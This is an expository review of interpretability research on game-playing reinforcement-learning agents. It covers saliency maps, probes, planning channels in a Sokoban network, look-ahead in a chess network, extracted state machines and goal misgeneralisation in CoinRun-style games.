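In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen looked at how other researchers had used saliency maps. They found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment. Some would have been hard to test, such as the claim that an agent saw a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

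Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations. Blurring produces images that never appear in the game, so they instead moved objects within the game and used the images it rendered.

Atrey and colleagues' first test used Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball above it, and saliency maps often highlight the tunnel. The test checked a popular explanation, that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them, which predicts that the highlight will follow the tunnel when the whole wall moves sideways. The highlight faded when the researchers moved the wall left and grew stronger when they moved it right. The agent's response depended on where the tunnel was, so the agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

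Another test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by fixing it or by making it count down from 3,000. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, often because it died early, but the score's saliency barely changed. The saliency maps correctly highlighted the score as something that affects the agent, though a human player would probably ignore it, but they gave almost no indication of how much each change would harm the agent's performance.

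The last explanation was that the Amidar agent notices nearby enemies and avoids them, because enemies had looked more salient to the researchers when close to the player. The researchers then measured the relationship between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames. Only two correlations were statistically significant, one positive and one negative, and moving an enemy closer had almost no effect on its saliency.

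These tests show that a convincing map can suggest a false explanation. They covered one agent in each of two games, so they do not show how often such explanations are wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by experiment.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A saliency map shows which parts of an image the output is sensitive to, but not what the network computes from them. To find out, researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained to identify a concept from a network's internal activations. They record the activations in many states, label each state with the concept, and train the classifier to predict the labels. Most probes are linear, meaning they only multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. A linear probe can do little computation of its own, so its success suggests that the network has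 already done most of the computation needed to identify the concept.

Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They trained linear probes to predict measures such as king safety from its activations. Programmers had written these measures by hand for Stockfish, another chess program.

A successful probe still needs to be compared with a baseline, because a probe might do just as well on the raw input or on the activations of an untrained network with random weights. In either case, its accuracy would be weak evidence of what the network learned in training.

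Even information that passes this test may not affect the agent's decisions. A warehouse robot's network might encode the floor's colour through several layers because nothing in training removed it. A probe could then identify the colour perfectly, even though no later layer uses it.

A probe can also detect a concept in activations that the network doesn't use. Suppose two activations, a and b, are almost always equal, but later layers use only a. A probe can predict the concept equally well from either, and may give each a weight of one half. If a researcher adds these weights to the activations to strengthen the concept, a rises by only 0.5, which has half the effect of adding 1 directly to a. INTERPRETER's Pong program had a similar flaw when it used the opponent's paddle in place of the ball.

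A researcher has to change part of a network to find out whether the network uses it. The simplest way is ablation, which usually means setting some activations to zero. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, removed blocks of units from small networks that swing up or balance a pole. On the balancing task, the agent generally performed as well as before even after losing half of its first layer. On other tasks, some ablations increased the return. An ablation may do no harm because the units do nothing, or because other units hold the same information. If performance falls, the network needs the units for something, but the result doesn't show what they represent. Researchers can learn more by setting an activation to a particular value and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

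### A network that plays Sokoban

Researchers have used all these methods on agents that play Sokoban. The player must push four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight area with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The game rewards planning ahead because one careless move can make a level impossible.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network, a "deep repeated ConvLSTM" (DRC), in 2019. It learns by trial and error, without a model of the game or a program that searches through possible moves. An encoder converts the picture of the level into grids of numbers, which three recurrent layers then process. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board.

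A layer calculates the new number for a square from the numbers in the three-by-three block around it, so information can travel only one square at each update. The layer uses the same small table of weights, called a kernel, for every square. The network runs its three layers three times before each action. The channels keep their numbers from one action to the next, which gives the agent a memory. A small conventional network then computes the move from the channels.

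These agents behave as if they plan. The one that Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* solves 76.6 per cent of medium-difficulty levels, and 81.3 per cent if it has to wait six steps before moving. Extra time would help an agent that was working out a plan, but it might also help one that was refining a large collection of rules of thumb, so behaviour alone does not show whether the agent plans.

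### Plans that a probe can read

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a DRC agent they had trained. They reasoned that an agent planning in Sokoban would need to represent, for each square, whether it will push a box off that square and in which direction, and whether it will step onto the square and from which side. Each of these two concepts has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

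Researchers trained a linear probe for each concept on the 32 numbers a layer holds for a single square. The labels came from the rest of the episode, so the probes had to predict what the agent would later do. These probes did far better than probes trained on the picture of the level. Adding the numbers from the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square in that square's numbers.

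The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although some had gaps. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and several often grew at once. Sometimes a route ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved with each round of computation.

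To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with the weights of random, untrained probes.

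| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent walks the long way, random probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Agent pushes a box the long way, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Agent pushes a box the long way, random probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random probes succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can sometimes make the agent leave it. The clearest result is therefore for boxes in the third layer, where the trained probes succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time and the random ones almost never did.

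### Plans in single channels

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan is often visible without a probe. For example, a single channel may be positive on the squares from which the agent will push a box right, and close to zero elsewhere. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups.

| Group | Channels | What the numbers represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where the agent will push a box in one direction |
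| Agent movement | 10 | Where the agent will walk in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned movements in two or more directions |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | The agent's next move |
| Next action, across the board | 4 | The same move, copied to every square |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could identify |

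The researchers call the 59 channels in the first three rows path channels. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover later steps. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push and passes it to a short-term channel once the agent has made the earlier push.

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should do more damage than erasing the other channels' memory. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by erasing what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recalculate whatever it could from the previous picture. This reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 per cent for the 59 path channels and by 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also tested a random 37 of them, which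 reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent. Memory in the path channels therefore matters much more per channel, though the agent also makes some use of memory in the others.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the labels by changing the channels at 10,000 moments of play in a way that should make the agent take a different action if the labels were correct.

| What the researchers changed | Success rate (%) |
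|---|---|
| Next action, across the board | 99.7 |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1 |
| Box movement | 86.3 |
| Agent movement | 53.2 |
| Box movement, through a probe | 82.5 |
| Agent movement, through a probe | 20.7 |

The two highest figures provide little evidence of planning, because those channels lie just before the output. The box-movement channels are better evidence, since they affect the action only through several further steps. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower score for agent movement to including moments when the agent was pushing a box, because the agent-movement channels matter only when it is not pushing one. They also argue that probes give weight to channels that are only correlated with the plan. This fits their results for agent movement, where changing the channels directly worked more than twice as often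 as using a probe. For box movement, the two methods differ by less than four percentage points, and their margins of error overlap.

### One plan on a small grid

The kernels show how the network builds a plan. In the grid below, simplified from examples in Taufeeque and colleagues' study, the agent stands above a box and has to move it to the target. Each arrow marks a square from which the agent will push the box and points in the direction of the push.

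| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | agent | | |
| Row 2 | | box ↓ | | |
| Row 3 | | ↓ | | |
| Row 4 | | → | → | target |

The network starts with the picture and no plan. The encoder's kernels detect the box and make both "down" and "right" positive at its square. They also detect the target and mark the squares next to it from which a push would land the box there, with "right" in row 4, column 3, and "down" in row 3, column 4.

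Other kernels then extend these first pieces of the route. A push down from row 2 moves the box to row 3, so the forward kernel for "down" copies the positive value one square lower. The box must reach column 3 before it can be pushed right from there, so the backward kernel for "right" copies its value one square left, to column 2. The two pieces now connect, because a push down from row 3 leaves the box in row 4, column 2, where "right" is already positive. At the same time, the same process builds a second route, with two pushes right and then two down.

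These kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of the game's rules. Separate kernels for turns pass a value from one direction's channel to another's. The turn kernels are weaker than the straight-line kernels, so the network tends to turn only when it cannot go straight.

Both routes are complete, but the agent can follow only one. At the box's square, the "down" and "right" channels compete through kernels that make each channel strengthen itself and weaken the others. If "down" starts at 0.50 and "right" at 0.48, and each new value is twice the channel's old value minus the other's, the values become 0.52 and 0.46, then 0.58 and 0.40, then 0.76 and 0.22. The gap triples each time, so even a tiny initial difference determines which direction wins. In a similar example in the paper, "down" won because its channel strengthened itself slightly more. In another level with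 two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels connecting the two channels, and both routes stayed active.

The network then turns the route into a move. A channel for the agent's own movement copies the "down" values one square higher, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. The next-action channels pick out the value at the agent's square and spread it over the board, and the agent moves down. After a second push, it steps left and then down to get behind the box, and pushes right twice.

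### Dead ends and long routes

If there were a wall in row 3, column 2, the box could not go down. The network gives walls negative values in the path channels, and the kernels that extend a plan also pass these values back along it, one square at a time. At the box's square, "down" would weaken until "right" was stronger.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a larger level in which the network first extends a route into a dead end. When they made the negative values near the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They then looked at many more cases in which part of a plan had faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. They suggest that negative values in short-term channels have other uses, such as in the competition between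 directions.

Another experiment tested whether the agent chooses routes by comparing their lengths. The agent loses 0.1 of reward at every step and usually takes the shortest route, but its path channels do not appear to represent length. Plans grow about one square at a time, so a shorter route usually connects first and then suppresses the alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues partly filled in two routes for the network, one of 13 squares and one of 7, leaving two squares to complete on each. The network chose the longer route. In ordinary play, an agent that compares lengths would usually behave like one that takes the first strong connection. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, too, only someone who read the programs could see this kind of difference.

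Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The case for search is good, but the claim that the agent has an internal goal depends on treating the numbers in the path channels as estimates of value. The researchers acknowledge that these numbers lack some features of an ordinary value function.

The researchers also used their account to fix a weakness in the network. It trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, and it fails on some much larger boards because the values fade after 10 to 15 squares. If each extension keeps 80 per cent of the previous value, 3.5 per cent is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the kernel weights by 1.2 raises the share kept to 96 per cent, which leaves 54 per cent after 15 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112 per cent, so the values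 grow until something else limits them.

The paper's own results look similar, but its numbers are inconsistent. According to the main text, scaling the path-extension kernels by 1.4 let the network solve a level of 40 by 40 squares. According to the more detailed appendix, the successful factor was 1.2, applied to all the kernels that maintain the hidden state, while a factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. The repair supports the idea that fading values cause the failures, but it does not show that the path kernels alone are responsible.

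### Looking ahead in a chess network

The DRC has a grid for each channel that matches Sokoban's small board. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, uses a larger network of a different design. Leela normally combines this network with a search through possible moves, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network has 109 million parameters and 15 layers, and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads move information between squares.

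Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A player who did not foresee the rook's move would have no reason to give up the knight.

Researchers tested a chess network for look-ahead with activation patching, a form of causal intervention. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the network preferred a different move. They ran the network on both positions, copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much the probability of the right move fell. If it barely changed, the copied activations held no important information that distinguished the two positions.

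In the middle layers, the destination square of the player's second move, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one layer reduced the probability of the correct first move by an average equivalent to a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.

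Jenner and colleagues then found an attention head that often carries information from the later destination (h4) to the earlier one (g6). Setting a single number in this head to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. The effect was generally much larger than that of removing the head's other 4,095 numbers together. They also trained a probe that could read the player's move after next from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy.

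This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, but it does not show how often the network does so in ordinary games, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that should require looking ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the analysis and found that the network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. The way it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

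### A correct answer that the network discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many positions in which Leela's network does not play the move its look-ahead mechanism points to, so finding a working mechanism is not enough to predict the network's move. They applied the network's final output step to the activations at each earlier layer, which shows what move the network would choose if it skipped the remaining layers. In 8,648 puzzles that met nearly the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues' set, an earlier layer chose the winning move but the complete network chose another.

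The network still used look-ahead in the puzzles it got wrong. The same patching, ablation and probing experiments gave results similar to those for solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The network has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97 per cent of the puzzles it got wrong, this estimate was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move the network chose.

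Most of the discarded solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. To test this, they changed the activations in one late layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles whose solutions it had discarded. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change corrected 519 answers and spoiled 129.

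A preference for safety is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment does not prove that removing it simply restored solutions that earlier layers had found. With the change, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Making the network more aggressive may help with puzzles generally, because many of their solutions are sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified how the network implements the preference.

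The result means that an agent might not play the winning line even if a probe correctly decodes it from a middle layer and an intervention confirms that it affects the output. To predict the agent's move, a researcher also has to know what the later layers do with the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues' account of the Sokoban network is more complete in this respect, because they traced the path from the plan through the next-action channels to the output.

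### How far the Sokoban results reach

The main objection to this work is that it uses small networks and neatly structured games. The researchers knew where to look for a Sokoban plan because such a plan fits naturally onto a grid, and the DRC stores its calculations on one. The numbers inside a network that drives a car or writes text do not correspond to squares on a board.

The explanation also leaves out a lot, even for Sokoban. Twenty-one channels have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan. Averaging many kernels gives a clean pattern, but most of the individual box-pushing kernels they display do not match it closely. An inspector could use the account to understand most of what the agent does, but not to guarantee that it will never make a particular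 mistake.

Taufeeque and colleagues answered part of the objection by examining four more networks trained from different random starting points. All four had long- and short-term path channels and kernels that extend plans in both directions, and most showed clear competition between directions. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But all five networks have the same design and play the same game. Evidence from other designs and games is less detailed. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a non-recurrent network that plays Sokoban and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man.

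A program can do much of the labelling, so manual labour is less of an obstacle. For the four extra networks, a program assigned the labels by measuring how well each channel predicted later movements. When checked against the original network, the program found all four channels that spread the next action over the board and three of the four that mark it at the agent's square. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed channels and false alarms, was 73.7 per cent for box- and agent-movement channels.

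The program can find a box-movement channel in another Sokoban network because people had already discovered that such channels exist. A researcher studying an unfamiliar agent would first have to work out what to look for, which the program cannot do.

Researchers have applied similar methods to much larger language models, usually with narrower results. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast their work with a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. That study explains many separate behaviours, but each explanation holds only for the particular text the researchers gave the model. A kernel in the Sokoban network does the same calculation on every board, so one explanation of it can cover levels that nobody has tried.

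## Experiments that change the environment

The Sokoban agent's route depends on where the walls and boxes are as well as on its network, so even a complete account of the network would not be enough to predict the route. To find out how much the environment contributes to opacity, researchers can keep a policy fixed and change its environment, or train similar agents in different environments. A complicated environment can make a short policy's behaviour unpredictable, a hard task can require a large policy, and a narrow training environment can make it unclear which rule the agent learned.

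### Simon's ant

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a steep slope at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Drawn on paper, its path is irregular and hard to describe. Simon argues that this complexity comes mostly from the beach, and that another small animal with a home in the same place might take a very similar path. He treats this as a testable hypothesis. One test would be to build an ant-sized machine with a few rules for slopes and obstacles and compare its behaviour with the ant's.

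Simon's claim is only about the ant's behaviour. He accepts that an ant's cells are complicated, but thinks that most of this detail may not affect where it walks. Similarly, most of the detail in a network with thousands of weights could have little effect on how the agent behaves.

Complicated behaviour can come from simple rules. Ian Stewart (1997), in *Travels with my Ant*, a public lecture on mathematics, calls the assumption that it must come from complicated rules "conservation of complexity". One counterexample is Langton's ant, a simulated insect named after the computer scientist Christopher Langton. It moves around a grid of squares that are all white at first. The ant turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then steps forward. The environment's only rule is that a square changes colour when the ant leaves it.

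The first four steps take the ant round a block of four squares and back to its starting square. That square is now black, so the ant turns left for the first time. For roughly 10,000 steps it moves about with no obvious order, and then it settles into a cycle of 104 steps that carries it away diagonally. If the squares kept their colours, the same policy would take the ant round the same four squares for ever. All the disorder therefore depends on how the environment responds. Someone who has memorised the policy would still have to simulate every step to find out where the ant will be after 5,000 steps.

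### How large a tree a task needs

Other tasks seem to need longer rules. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far they could shrink a decision tree before its return fell. They used VIPER, which imitates a network, and a new method that improves a tree directly from the rewards it earns. For each tree size, they took the best result from six training runs.

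| Task | What the agent has to do | Endpoints for a near-optimal return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Keep an upright pole balanced | 4 |
| Frozen Lake, 4 by 4 | Cross slippery ice without falling into a hole | 8 |
| Pendulum | Bring a hinged arm upright and hold it there | 16 |
| CartPoleSwingup | Swing a hanging pole up, then balance it | 64 or at least 128 |

The last row has two figures because the paper's main text gives 64, while a caption gives at least 128. Either way, CartPoleSwingup needed at least 16 times as many endpoints as CartPole. The two tasks share the cart, the pole and the two actions. The main differences are that in CartPoleSwingup the pole starts hanging down, and the reward depends on how upright the pole is and how close the cart is to the centre.

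Vos and Verwer print a CartPoleSwingup tree that they limited to 32 endpoints. When the cart is far to the left or right, the tree usually moves it back toward the middle. The branches for the two sides are roughly mirror images and easy to follow. The branch for the middle of the track is longer, and Vos and Verwer do not go through it. They say the whole tree may be too large to interpret completely.

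These are the smallest trees that the two methods found, but smaller ones might exist. The result also depends on the search method, since VIPER did better on Pendulum with 8 or 16 endpoints and the direct method did better on CartPoleSwingup with 16 to 128. Tree size also depends on the kind of test used. In Pong, one comparison between two heights replaced many thresholds.

A larger environment does not always require a larger tree. On a 12-by-12 Frozen Lake, which has nine times as many squares as the small one, VIPER's trees averaged 0.62 with at most 16 endpoints, compared with 0.64 for networks trained by Q-learning.

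### What Sokoban's hardness implies

In the late 1990s, Joseph Culberson proved that deciding whether a Sokoban level is solvable is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Complete" means that an efficient program can turn any of these problems into a Sokoban level that is solvable exactly when the answer is yes. Most experts therefore believe that no method can quickly decide, for levels of every size, whether they are solvable.

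This limits what a reader can learn from a policy. Each push leaves a new Sokoban level, so an inspector checking whether a push has made a large level impossible has to solve the same hard problem, even if the policy is completely clear.

The theorem implies little about any one small board. Four boxes can be placed in an eight-by-eight area in at most 635,376 ways, with 60 squares left for the player. That makes at most about 38 million positions, which an ordinary computer can search completely.

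The theorem also does not show that a policy for Sokoban must be long. A program that tries every sequence of moves, starting with the shortest, fits on a page and eventually solves every level that has a solution. Any programmer could read it, but they would have to carry out the search to predict its first move on a large level. An agent that has to move quickly needs shortcuts, which make its policy longer. How many it needs depends on the levels it will face and how often it is allowed to fail. For example, the Sokoban network's small kernels leave about a quarter of medium-difficulty levels unsolved.

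### Counting what a policy remembers

An agent's memory can also make its policy harder to read. Simon preferred to count a person's memory as part of the environment the person adapts to, but someone reading an agent's policy has to understand its memory whether it counts as part of the agent or the environment.

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, tried to replace this memory with a short list of states. Their Atari agents had a memory of 32 numbers, all of which could change at every step. They trained a small network to compress these numbers into a code whose entries could only be −1, 0 or 1, and to rebuild the numbers from that code. They trained a second network to do the same for the features the agent extracts from the screen. They then inserted both networks into the agent and, where performance fell, trained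 the combined network to match the original agent's action probabilities.

Koul and colleagues then ran the agent and recorded which memory code followed each combination of memory code and observation code. They used a standard algorithm to merge codes that could replace each other without changing the agent's actions. The result is a Moore machine, which has a fixed list of states, one action for each state, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and observation.

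A warehouse robot that obeys an alarm could use a machine with two states, "driving" and "held". An alarm switches the machine to "held", an all-clear switches it to "driving", and silence leaves the state unchanged. The robot can therefore either drive or stay still during silence, and it only has to remember the current state.

Koul and colleagues tested the method on artificial tasks for which they already knew the smallest possible machine, and it recovered that machine exactly in 11 of 12 tests. They then applied the method to six Atari games, with four code lengths.

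| Game | States | Distinct observations | Network's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong | 3–4 | 10–12 | 21 | 21 |
| Space Invaders | 6–12 | 27–35 | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 |
| Breakout | 8–11 | 27–30 | 773 | 377–423 |
| Boxing | 13–14 | 79–119 | 100 | 97–100 |
| Bowling | 24–33 | 1 | 60 | 60 |

The Freeway machine moves up at every step, so all the weights in that network encoded a single constant action. In Pong, the machine that Koul and colleagues describe in detail has one state for each action. Its next state depends only on the current observation, so it needs no memory, although the network had one.

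The Bowling machine does not use the screen. It plays a fixed opening sequence and then repeats a loop of actions. Koul and colleagues point out that this is not obvious from watching it play. Such a policy can work because they used deterministic versions of the games, in which the same actions always have the same results. Random starting positions would be a good test of whether an agent had learned anything more than the sequence.

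The machines for Breakout and Space Invaders are less faithful. After the player clears the first wall in Breakout, the game continues only if the player presses the fire button. The machine never presses it and waits until time runs out. Koul and colleagues attribute the lower scores to rare parts of the game that the codes represented poorly. The small machines for these two games therefore describe noticeably worse players. A machine with few states can also be hard to understand when its observations have no names. The Boxing machine has at least 79 observations, and the researchers had not worked out what they mean.

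### "Get the coin" or "go right"

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The character starts at the far left of each level, and the coin, which is the only reward, is at the far right. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on as many as they like.

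Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that had lost its skills would have died or become stuck.

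The agent's behaviour in training could not have shown which of the two rules it had learned. Suppose the developers had rewarded it for reaching the right-hand end instead of the coin. On every training level, it would have received the same reward at the same step. The training program uses only observations, actions and rewards, so it would have made the same changes to the weights. Even a regulator with the full training records, including the correct reward function, could not tell which rule the agent had learned. Some ambiguity about goals remains after every possible experiment, but here moving one object was enough to distinguish the two rules.

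When the coin was moved, a standard agent kept running to the right after passing it, which a tester who counts only collected coins could easily miss. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that this agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with a moved coin, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding hazards and not getting stuck.

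"Go right" was also only one possible description of what the agents had learned. In training, the coin stood next to a wall, so the agents might have learned to head for the wall. Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going right every time.

Training also produced a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and helps train the policy. The critic's estimate was highest next to the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. So even a reader who has the weights can infer the wrong goal by looking at a part of the network that does not choose the actions.

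### How much variety removes the ambiguity

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much better at going for the coin in the test levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

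Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. Results improved, but the agents kept using the location as a shortcut until the region was quite large.

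An agent can learn the wrong rule even when that rule matches the reward imperfectly in training. In another maze, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good habit. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

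An agent can confuse colour and shape in the same way. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents follow a narrower rule than a preference for colour over shape. The agents detect the target through a specific colour channel, one of the three grids of numbers that make up a digital image, and can do so without anything like a concept of yellow.

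### When varied levels make features clearer

Training on varied levels may also make a network's internal features easier to interpret. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a network that had learned to play the original version of CoinRun. They used a program to combine the channels of one middle layer into a few features, then looked at which parts of the screen activated each feature and how that feature affected the network's estimate of success. Some features responded to coins, others to enemies or buzzsaws.

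To check the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent of levels, and other failures hardly changed. The feature therefore did what its label suggested. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed on 32.20 per cent of levels, so the network also had other ways of detecting them.

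The researchers found interpretable features only in networks trained on many game levels. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that a network will usually develop interpretable features if its training examples vary enough, and will not otherwise. The examples have to vary at the same level of abstraction as the features, such as that of whole objects. A network can memorise 100 game levels, but to handle 100,000 it has to detect what they have in common, such as enemies and platforms, which people already have words for.

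Hilton and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers independently rated eight features per network, without being told how many levels the network had trained on. The table gives averages calculated from their published results.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (%) | Features rated interpretable (%) | Lowest and highest rating (%) |
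|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 12.8 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35.0 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 84.7 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 | 70–96 |

The ratings were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The increase between 1,000 and 10,000 levels still looks real, because the lowest rating at 10,000 is more than twice the highest at 1,000. There is no such trend below 1,000 levels, even though the networks were already getting better at unseen levels. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

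If the hypothesis is right, varied training levels help only with the aspects of the game that vary. CoinRun's program rearranges objects but uses only a small set of pictures for them. The network's features for objects were readable, while its features for finer visual detail seemed to be mostly memorised patterns of colour. This would also explain why 100,000 levels taught Langosco and colleagues' agents about obstacles but left the goal ambiguous, since the coin never moved.

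### Whether richer environments make policies harder to read

Many people expect richer environments to make policies harder to read. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) introduced ForageWorld, where agents have to find scattered food and avoid threats, which takes a lot of memory and planning. In its summary of the work, the Kempner Institute at Harvard argues that a score used to be enough to assess an agent, because in older tasks only one strategy earned a high reward. Open-ended tasks allow many strategies, so researchers have to study behaviour much more closely.

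The argument is reasonable for ForageWorld, but CoinRun shows that a high score could mislead in simple games too. The two sides are also partly talking about different things. A richer environment gives an observer more behaviour to explain, but the diversity hypothesis is about the features inside the network, which could become clearer even as the behaviour becomes more complicated.

Later studies test the hypothesis only indirectly. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* examines a network that plays Heist, another game with generated levels, and has the same number of convolutional layers as Hilton and colleagues' network. It calls replication in other environments and network designs the most critical target for future work. *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (2024) uses generated levels because fixed Atari scenes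 could not settle whether networks group situations by meaning. Both studies used varied levels from the start, so they are poor tests of what the variety contributes.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) varied the training data in an experiment that counted competing explanations of a network. Across 100 repetitions, the researchers changed how evenly the different inputs occurred, which they measured in bits of entropy. They looked for circuits (parts of a network that reproduce its output) and counted the ways to interpret each one. Each extra bit was associated with 326 fewer circuits and about 174,000 fewer interpretations in total, but 1,235 more interpretations per circuit. When they started from candidate algorithms and searched for them in the network, the training data made no significant difference. More even data may rule out some rival explanations, although changing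 how often the same inputs occur is different from adding new levels.

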